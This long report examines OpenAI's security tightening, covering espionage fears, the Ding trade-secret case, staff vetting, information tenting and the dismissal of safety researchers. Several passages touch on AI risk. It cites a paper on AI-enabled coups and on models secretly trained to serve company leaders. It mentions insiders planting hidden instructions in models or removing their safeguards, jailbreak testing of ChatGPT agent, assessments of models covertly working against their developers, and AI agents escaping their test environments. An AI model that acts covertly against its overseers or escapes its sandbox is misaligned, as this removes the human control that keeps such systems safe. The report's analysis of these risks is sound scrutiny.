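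The bulletin, ODNI's *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors*, is mostly about investors. It describes foreign funds that hide their owners behind intermediaries, and others that ask for a start-up's secrets during due diligence, then withdraw the offer. In one case, a British firm began handing over its technology to a Chinese buyer in exchange for part of the purchase price. The buyer abandoned the deal, and the firm faced bankruptcy.

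Only one of the bulletin's examples concerns employees. In 2023 the head of an American start-up told Congress that some Chinese venture capital firms may pay start-ups' employees for technology and then fund Chinese competitors to sell it. That start-up was suing defendants in China for trade secret theft, so its head had a stake in the issue. The bulletin gives no actual case of such a payment.

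The advice is closer to what OpenAI reportedly did. ODNI told start-ups to identify their "crown jewels", compartmentalise them, protect them physically and virtually, and limit access to people who needed it. Following this advice would lead a company to something like tents and locked rooms. But the bulletin offers little evidence that foreign governments were placing spies among the staff of AI companies.

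According to OpenAI, a group with apparent ties to China targeted the company itself a few months later, posing as a ChatGPT user and sending customer-support emails to its employees (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). Phishing means tricking someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. The attempt suggests that people linked to China were interested in OpenAI's staff, but vetting would not have helped, because phishing requires a careless employee rather than a disloyal one.

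### The Google conviction, and the half that a judge overturned

In January 2026, Ding, a former Google engineer, was found guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to run thousands of processors as one supercomputer. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai that recruits technical experts, and wrote that he planned to help China match international levels of computing power.

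Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out part of Ding's conviction on 20 August 2026. He overturned all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft counts in place. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the two sets of charges differ only in whether Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

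According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the judge found too little evidence that Ding had this intention or knowledge when he was uploading the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. The dates help explain the ruling, since his application to the Shanghai programme, the clearest sign that he wanted to help the state, came months after that period.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Linwei Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

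As things stand, the case proves that an engineer stole AI secrets to start a competing business, not that he spied for China. The Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026 still described the January verdict as one for stealing "on behalf of China" and did not mention its reversal.

Espionage may still be common, since successful spies rarely end up in court. Security analysts told the Financial Times in 2024 that Chinese intelligence agencies were "persistent" and targeted companies across the Fortune 500. But very few cases have been proven at AI companies, and the public argument for the fear is based mainly on the value of AI secrets and on what such analysts say.

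### Poaching and Altman's leaked remarks

In an article that BDTechTube reposted, TechCrunch speculated that poaching by American rivals and leaks of Altman's remarks might also have prompted the changes. Those reasons would explain some of the measures better than others.

The risk of poaching is a good explanation for tenting. California law generally lets employees leave for a competitor at any time, and a company can't erase what they remember. If Meta hires a researcher who has worked in only one tent, it gains knowledge of only that project.

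Leaks of Altman's remarks explain much less of the tightening. When a chief executive speaks to thousands of employees, any of them can repeat what he said, and offline computers or fingerprint readers can't prevent that. OpenAI could discourage such leaks by investigating them and dismissing those responsible, as it was already doing before DeepSeek released R1. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for alleged leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

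On 19 June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had begun screening staff more closely because they feared that foreign governments would use compromised workers to reach company data. The newspaper's sources worked directly with the companies, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. Fear of spies probably explains the vetting, since neither poaching nor press leaks would give OpenAI much reason to look into its employees' foreign ties. TechCrunch's explanation accounts for tenting at least as well. The two motives are compatible, and OpenAI has not said which mattered more.

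### What "enhanced vetting" can involve

The closer checks described in the June 2024 report covered existing employees as well as applicants, according to Saxena's summary for the news site Asia Financial. The July 2025 coverage had left this unclear. The checks were already under way seven months before R1 and five weeks before the government's bulletin, so neither can have prompted them. The "enhanced vetting", in OODA Loop's words, that sources described to the newspaper in 2025 may have been a further tightening or the same programme. The details of the checks remain undisclosed.

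Strider Technologies, a screening firm, collects data on how foreign agencies approach companies, including the "talent plans" through which China recruits scientists abroad. Its software then flags people for further screening. There are no reports that OpenAI is a customer.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article, recommends matching each employee's screening to the harm they could do. It borrows from the rules for companies that handle military technology and from government security clearances.

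| What the employee can do | Suggested check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | legal status and government lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or test them for help with weapons or cyberattacks | also travel, continuing contacts and business ties abroad |
| Move model weights or disable a model's safeguards | also foreign loyalties and money troubles, with a detailed questionnaire and repeated checks |

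Repeated checks matter because people change after a company hires them. Google hired Ding in 2019, but his first uploads and his talks with a Chinese start-up date from 2022, so a check at hiring would have found nothing. A later questionnaire might have failed too, since prosecutors said he never told Google about his Chinese ventures. An alarm for large uploads to personal accounts would probably have been more useful, and would not have depended on where he came from.

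California law limits how secretly OpenAI can screen its staff. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background must describe the inquiry in writing, obtain written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a job candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but the person being screened could not correct mistakes in the file.

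### Whom the checks fall on

Design & Reuse, an industry website, wrote that several insiders and observers feared the new policies could alienate employees of Asian descent or subject people to undue scrutiny because of their nationality. City AM raised a similar concern about high-trust jobs and noted that much of Silicon Valley's technical workforce is of Asian descent. Neither named anyone at OpenAI who had been treated this way. The coverage includes no response from the company on this point.

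The worry has a statistical basis. Suppose a company employs 3,000 honest people and three spies, and 600 of the honest employees have family in China. A screening tool flags all three spies, 20% of those 600 and 1% of the other 2,400. It flags 147 people in total:

- 3 spies
- 120 honest employees with family in China
- 24 other honest employees

Any test for something very rare will produce mostly false alarms unless it is extremely accurate. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a screening tool flags every spy, but 98% of its flags are wrong, and an honest employee with family in China is 20 times as likely to be flagged as a colleague without such ties.

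One defence of such checks is that they don't accuse anyone. A security analyst told the Financial Times in 2024 that ties to certain countries could leave a person open to exploitation "even if they do not want to cause the company harm". That is true if, for example, an intelligence officer threatens an engineer's parents. But this defence does little to help the 120 honest employees if a flag keeps them off the best projects.

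Just Security proposes a better approach, which is to judge people by their contacts and conduct and never by nationality alone. Some staff will still bear more of the burden than others, because an engineer who visits her parents in Shanghai every year has regular travel and continuing contacts in China. The burden will be smaller if the company treats a flag as a reason to ask questions and applies the strictest checks only to the few jobs with access to model weights.

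A company that excluded all foreigners would lose much of its talent. Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad, according to figures that Just Security cites. Among researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38% had earned their first degree in China. Anthropic briefly faced such a rule in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of the company's models. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department withdrew the requirement on 30 June.

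### Why did OpenAI dismiss insider-risk staff?

In June 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed some of its insider risk team, weeks before the Financial Times described a clampdown. According to Wccftech, OpenAI said it needed the changes because it faced a wider set of threats as it grew.

The two reports look contradictory. A company worried about spies would seem to need the people who watch for them.

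But OpenAI dismissed only some of the insider risk team, and the Financial Times's sources said that security staff were increasing overall. A company can replace specialists with a larger group that has different skills, or give their work to another department. By September 2026 OpenAI had a "global security investigations team", which examined employees' phones after the Astra leak, according to The Wall Street Journal, so someone was doing at least part of the insider risk team's work a year later. In a document about its partnerships with other countries, OpenAI promised to keep investing in defences against insider threats.

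A reorganisation is more likely, though "an expanded set of threats" is vague enough to fit almost any dismissal. OpenAI has not released the before-and-after headcounts that would settle the question.

OpenAI could also have strengthened its measures for preventing theft while temporarily weakening its ability to detect it. Tents, network rules and fingerprint readers serve the first purpose, and an insider risk team serves the second. The Alfozan case is consistent with this possibility, since he allegedly recorded meetings for weeks before anyone found a device, but it came more than a year after the dismissals and may have had other causes.

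### Does secrecy weaken oversight?

Information tenting keeps a project's details from spies, but also from colleagues who might object to them. Fewer people can notice if the project is dangerous or if its managers are breaking the company's rules.

The arithmetic is the same as for leaks. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of recognising a hidden danger and reporting it, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, a report is almost certain. If 50 know, the chance is 64%, and if five know, it is 10%. The real chances for small groups may be lower, because members of a tent often work for the same manager and want the same project to succeed.

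*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applied this argument to an extreme case, the seizure of power. People who want to seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, any of whom could refuse or raise the alarm. If AI systems could do the work instead, the leaders of an AI company might need hardly anyone. The paper warned in particular about leaders who alone control very capable systems, and about systems secretly trained to serve them. Strict tenting would make both easier to hide.

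Complaints about secrecy at OpenAI predate the reports of tenting. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. His account concerns publication, so it doesn't show that employees were hiding dangers from one another.

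The opposing argument is that restricted access limits what any one insider can do. An employee who wants to plant hidden instructions in a model, or remove its safeguards, needs access to the weights and the training code. If several people must approve each change, the employee also needs accomplices. The same rule would restrain a chief executive who is not exempt from it. *AI-Enabled Coups* itself recommends strong information security for this reason.

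A company can resolve much of the disagreement by separating permission to know about a project from permission to change it. OpenAI could let hundreds of employees read a project's safety results while allowing only a handful to change the weights. The objection about oversight applies fully to tenting, which restricts knowledge, but much less to multi-party approval, which restricts changes.

A company can also add an independent assessor to the tent. In the example with five members, if OpenAI added an assessor with a 50% chance of recognising and reporting the danger, the chance of a report would rise from 10% to 55%, and only one more person would know the secret. This works only if the assessor can report to someone outside the tent without being fired for it.

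### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given METR, the outside testing group, limited access for that investigation and made Korbak its main technical contact.

The dismissals followed the company's search for the source of the Astra leak. According to The Wall Street Journal, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to chat with an outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni said the investigators named this researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, who had been chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research and had worked on METR's inquiry, denies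 giving confidential information to reporters.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October, after they published a letter to the company's safety leadership, OpenAI added that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement, in which OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The company did not describe the information or the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

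The researchers say they heard more specific reasons in person but received nothing in writing. Korbak's account appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, Balesni's in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Wang's in The Wall Street Journal.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
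|---|---|---|
| Korbak | the way he communicated with METR | talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | he spoke too much to outside safety groups | he never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Wang | she repeatedly accessed an executive's email | she had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI began its investigation after a leak to the press, but it has not publicly accused any of the three of being The Information's source. The reasons Korbak and Balesni describe for the dismissals concern contact with safety organisations. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. OpenAI says Signal was not an approved channel, though using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

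The researchers may have broken a real rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because of whom they were talking to. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If OpenAI tolerated them among other employees, the rule alone would not explain the decision, but neither side has published evidence of how OpenAI treated anyone else.

If the argument that secrecy weakens oversight is right, the remaining staff will say less to outsiders. Korbak says former colleagues have told him this. In their letter, the three wrote that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. These reports come second-hand from people in a dispute with the company. OpenAI responds that many of its researchers work productively with outside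 safety organisations.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from outside scrutiny. The company's November agreements with four outside assessors are evidence against a general pullback, but they reveal less about whether an engineer would now contact an assessor on her own initiative.

Tighter limits on access might have helped Wang, who could open the email only because of a leftover permission. But Korbak's work required him to pass information to METR, so he would have had to judge what to pass on however tight the limits were. He has since asked AI companies to write clear rules on what employees may tell auditors. Anthropic's list of subjects that its employees should not share with METR comes close. With a list like that, OpenAI could have named the item it believed the researchers had disclosed, and they could have answered the charge.

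## How the reports fit what OpenAI said before and since

OpenAI had been making public statements about its security for more than two years when the Financial Times described the company's clampdown in July 2025. These statements included promises, descriptions of existing practice, and hopes for the future. They help show how much of the clampdown was new, especially when read alongside former employees' complaints and OpenAI's later conduct.

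### What OpenAI had promised by June 2025

In July 2023, OpenAI and six other AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for proprietary and unreleased model weights, including limiting access to employees whose jobs required it. This commitment did not cover code or research notes.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties security to how dangerous a model is. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to tailor its security to any model with a high or critical level of risk, "to prevent model exfiltration". Under the more specific April 2025 version, a model has High capability in biology if, for example, it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI may release such a model only with "security controls meeting High standard". At the next level, Critical, it must "halt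 further development" until it has specified adequate controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, notes that High capability in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement also triggers the security requirement.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the thresholds map to "specific operational commitments". These commitments specify when OpenAI must act but are much less specific about what it must do. The examples of safeguards are not "a definitive checklist", an internal advisory group judges whether the protections are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

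The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. A competitor's release could therefore justify weaker protection under the framework, whereas the newspaper's sources said DeepSeek's release led to stronger protection. But the framework is about preventing severe harm, and DeepSeek's release threatened OpenAI's commercial lead.

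On 26 March 2025, two months after R1 came out, OpenAI published *Security on the Path to AGI*. Much of the post describes work already under way. OpenAI had hired SpecterOps, a security firm, to run simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, and was using its own AI models to help detect real attacks. It was also recruiting more security engineers. The passage on Stargate, its data-centre project, is more aspirational. OpenAI wrote that it was working with partners to adopt "zero-trust" designs, which verify every request even if it comes from inside the network, and to ensure that physical safeguards "evolve in tandem with our AI capabilities". The post mentions neither DeepSeek nor distillation.

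OpenAI made its broadest promise in a May 2025 paper about its partnerships with other governments. It said it would maintain "explicit and continuous oversight over all personnel with access" to its information systems, intellectual property and models, and that nobody would get access without its direct approval. This went further than the White House commitment because intellectual property includes research and code. OpenAI also claimed that it already invested deeply in monitoring and auditing to keep access "tightly controlled and rigorously enforced", but it gave no figures or test results to support this.

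### The break-in OpenAI kept private

OpenAI's critics date its security problems to well before these promises. Early in 2023, a hacker broke in and copied details of its technology from an employee forum. Executives told staff at a meeting that April and informed the board, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The New York Times revealed the break-in on 4 July 2024, in an article the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

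Two people familiar with the incident told the newspaper the executives' reasons. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and the executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a state's hacker would also try to look like a private individual. OpenAI did not call the FBI, which could have helped it tell the difference.

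On 11 April 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. It wrote that it invested heavily in making its systems "safe and secure" and that transparency was crucial. It did not mention the break-in, which it told its staff about that same month. When the break-in became public more than a year later, a spokesperson told Jackson that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

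In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI later dismissed for alleged leaking, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". The memo warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, according to the Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. He shared it with some board members later that year, after the break-in. The New York Times had already described a memo to the board in which he argued that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

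OpenAI replied that it appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but disagreed with his account of its security, "notably this incident", which it had dealt with before he joined. His knowledge of the break-in was therefore second-hand, which makes him a weaker witness to how OpenAI handled it, but his main argument was about what a foreign agency could steal in the future. Aschenbrenner says his dismissal was politically motivated, while OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to it. Either way, board members had a written warning about Chinese espionage more than a year before DeepSeek released R1.

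In the same New York Times article, Matt Knight, then head of security, said OpenAI had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". The newspaper reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were "already locking down their technical operations", a year before the Financial Times reported a clampdown.

### What OpenAI wrote ten days after the report

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and run code, on 17 July 2025. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as High capability in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold and called the decision precautionary, but the decision meant that its framework required High security controls.

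The short security section of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for the launch, lists "access control, infrastructure hardening, egress controls, and monitoring" as protections for the weights. OpenAI had used the same words in its biology post of 18 June, before the newspaper's report, and the system card acknowledges that the company had already described this approach. Both documents also mention an insider-risk programme, although OpenAI had reportedly just dismissed some of the staff who did that work. The security section does not mention tents, fingerprint readers or offline systems.

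OpenAI also claimed in the system card to have "additional security controls" for a helpful-only version of the model, which has had little or no training to refuse dangerous requests. Theft of this version would be especially dangerous because the thief could ask it about biological weapons without having to get past its refusals. OpenAI did not say what the additional controls were.

The system card gives far more evidence about misuse by customers. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get dangerous answers out of the model. The testing group FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing it, and the UK's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many questions, which OpenAI then fixed. The system card includes no comparable test of whether someone could steal the weights, and theft is not among the four remaining risks it discusses.

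*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, called the security section "one vacuous paragraph". It said that OpenAI probably believed it had met its High standard but had not clearly said so, and that the standard was vague enough to make such a claim "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". OpenAI did not expand the section much afterwards. Security controls take up less than a page of its March 2026 system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*.

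### What staff and outside researchers reported in 2026

Reuters' five sources said that employees had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. They argued that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information relatively easily, partly because of the monorepo.

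OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in its defences. She said its recent actions showed "that program doing its job". The discovery of a recorder behind a television partly supports her claim, but she did not explain what the leaders had done about the earlier warnings.

Three of Reuters' sources said that employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models, and that OpenAI did not regularly review the tools or always test the changes for security problems. A sandbox is meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. A researcher might, for instance, open a connection so that a model can download software, and leave it open after the test. OpenAI told Reuters that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It did not say when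 the reviews began, so they could have been part of the 2025 clampdown or a response to the Hugging Face attack.

Frenkel and colleagues reported a related warning in The New York Times. Months before the attack, two employees emailed executives that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the article, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The reporters saw messages, which are stronger evidence than former employees' recollections. But the warning was mainly about controlling AI models, and a company can do that carelessly and still guard its secrets well.

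The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Reuters reported similar findings, which makes it less likely that the lawsuit distorted the Times's account, though some of the same employees may have spoken to both outlets.

Outsiders also got into OpenAI's monorepo, in July 2026. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the Hacktron researchers opened one harmless request to change the code and stopped without reading any of the code. They showed that an intruder could get access, but not what the intruder would have found. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, first told them it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, and later apologised. OpenAI paid them $6,500, though it had advertised up to $100,000 for exceptional findings since March 2025.

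### The repairs of August and November

One of Reuters' sources said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure. Other accounts of what seems to be the same effort differ. Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences* that OpenAI had assigned 25% of its "product engineers" to find and fix vulnerabilities. Production engineers usually keep services running, while product engineers usually build features. TechRadar reported in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* that OpenAI had asked a quarter of its developers to "set aside some time".

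The difference in time matters more than the difference in job title. If the quarter came to 100 engineers, a month of full-time work would amount to 100 months of labour, while one day a week would amount to 20. None of the accounts gives the number of engineers or the length of the effort. Even one day a week would have taken time away from other work, which makes it more convincing than a general statement about investment.

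In early November, OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint", in which researchers from Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. Days earlier, Cathedral had said that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. OpenAI also offered up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional reports of security flaws, according to its statement as reproduced by Mediafax, a Romanian news agency.

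OpenAI announced the sprint after Reuters had asked about employees' warnings. The inquiry may have affected the timing, but OpenAI probably began arranging the partnership before Reuters asked. The announcement was also an advertisement for the products OpenAI had used to secure itself. The engineers in the earlier effort had used Codex, which OpenAI sells, and the company was offering its cybersecurity models to other organisations at the same time.

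Later in November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, but the case could force OpenAI to produce internal records showing what its managers knew and when.

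The four outside groups that OpenAI let in that month are less likely to answer questions about theft. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards". Apollo Research, for example, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR's work on monitoring may show something about how well OpenAI watches its training systems, but nobody has announced an assessment of tenting, vetting or office security.

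OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons including security risks and the protection of intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions the article cites come from Apollo's own announcement. They are understandable for a company that fears leaks, but they make it harder for an outsider to find out whether the protections work.

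### Was OpenAI extending an existing programme?

In tightening security, OpenAI may have been extending a programme it had already described, or correcting practice that had fallen short of that description. The report of the clampdown may also have served to show governments and customers that OpenAI took security seriously. All three explanations could be true, since OpenAI could have extended one measure and introduced another to fix a weakness, and someone could have wanted the public to hear about either.

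If OpenAI was extending an existing programme, its earlier statements should mention the same kinds of protection. OpenAI had mentioned most of these kinds of protection before, but had described only two of the reported measures as existing practice.

| Reported in July 2025 | Earlier public statement | What kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked network connections | the same rule for the research environment, June 2024 | description of practice |
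| Stricter control of information | limited access to sensitive files and systems, June 2024 | description of practice |
| Closer vetting of staff | continuous oversight of people with access, May 2025 | promise |
| Offline systems | isolation for the most sensitive work, May 2024 | aspiration |
| Tighter security at data centres | physical safeguards that keep up with AI, March 2025 | aspiration |
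| Tents | none of the statements above | |
| Fingerprint readers | none of the statements above | |

The explanation also requires that the programme existed. OpenAI's descriptions can't prove that, but the Financial Times' sources independently said the work began in 2024. Tenting was also in use that year, so its absence from the public statements doesn't mean it was new in 2025. OpenAI may have chosen not to disclose it.

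If OpenAI was extending its existing programme, one would also expect its description of its security to change little after the report, and the system card repeated the June text. This is only weak evidence, because companies often reuse safe wording even when they start something new. Suppose someone thinks an extension and a new programme equally likely, and expects an unchanged text 80% of the time with an extension and 60% with a new programme. After seeing the system card, they should put the probability of an extension at 57%, up from 50%.

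OpenAI also had its own deadline, separate from DeepSeek. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported the company's warning on 18 June 2025 that models with a higher biological risk were coming. Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and it needed High security controls before it could release ChatGPT agent in July. In a 2026 post about Astra, OpenAI cited the June 2025 preparations as an example of the framework guiding its work.

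A company facing that deadline would have tightened security around its weights by the summer of 2025 even if DeepSeek had never released R1. That fits the spokesperson's denial that OpenAI was reacting to a particular incident. The deadline explains tenting less well, because tents mainly protect research secrets rather than weights. DeepSeek better explains any new urgency about protecting those secrets.

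### Was it correcting practice that had fallen short?

This explanation is right only if OpenAI's security before July 2025 was weaker than it had said publicly, its leaders knew this, and the new measures addressed the difference.

There is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew of complaints, though they may have disagreed with the critics. Aschenbrenner's memo reached board members, and Reuters' sources described years of warnings.

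It is harder to show that OpenAI fell short of a particular statement. The 2023 break-in happened before the White House commitments, so it can't have violated them. Most of the staff complaints have no dates, and they are mainly about code, research notes and internal tools, while OpenAI's most specific promises were about weights. No source reports that anyone stole OpenAI's weights or that too many people had access to them.

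The May 2025 paper is the most vulnerable to criticism, because in it OpenAI claimed to tightly control access to its intellectual property. According to the engineer's essay *Reflections on OpenAI*, the company still had a giant monorepo at about that time. Few people would call access tightly controlled if most engineers could read the details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI could reply that it had approved each of those engineers and kept its most sensitive work elsewhere.

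Some of the reported measures would have addressed known weaknesses. Tenting, for example, could have limited what the 2023 hacker found. But the people who spoke to the Financial Times connected the faster pace to DeepSeek, and nobody has said that the break-in or the memo led to tenting.

In 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and outsiders reached the monorepo, which suggests that the 2025 clampdown had not corrected OpenAI's main weaknesses. These serious failures don't prove that the reported measures failed, because regular sandbox reviews were not among them, but they do show that the measures left large gaps. A spokesperson told the New York Times in September 2026 that OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The case that OpenAI corrected its main weaknesses is therefore stronger for the repairs of August 2026 than for the clampdown.

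### Was the report meant to reassure governments and customers?

OpenAI had both foreign governments and American officials to reassure. In its May 2025 paper, it was trying to persuade foreign governments to build AI infrastructure with it, and it wrote that it was also "proactively engaging" with the American officials who oversee export controls. An article about locked rooms and isolated computers would help with both groups, as would the spokesperson's remark that OpenAI wanted to lead the industry in security.

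But the benefit to OpenAI does not show that anyone arranged the article for that purpose. If OpenAI had authorised the sources, the article would probably have been flattering and the company would probably have confirmed it. Instead, the article included a complaint about tenting, and the coverage quotes no confirmation of the measures from OpenAI. The sources may have spoken for other reasons, such as pride in their work or annoyance at the new rules.

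OpenAI had a good opportunity to publicise the clampdown in its system card of 17 July, which covered a model it treated as potentially dangerous and which governments and safety researchers were likely to read closely. Instead, it reused a paragraph from June. If OpenAI had wanted credit for measures such as fingerprint readers, it would probably have mentioned them there, unless it preferred not to put them in writing. Critics can test a written claim against the company's later conduct, as they have done with its other promises, but they can't hold OpenAI to what an unnamed person told a newspaper.
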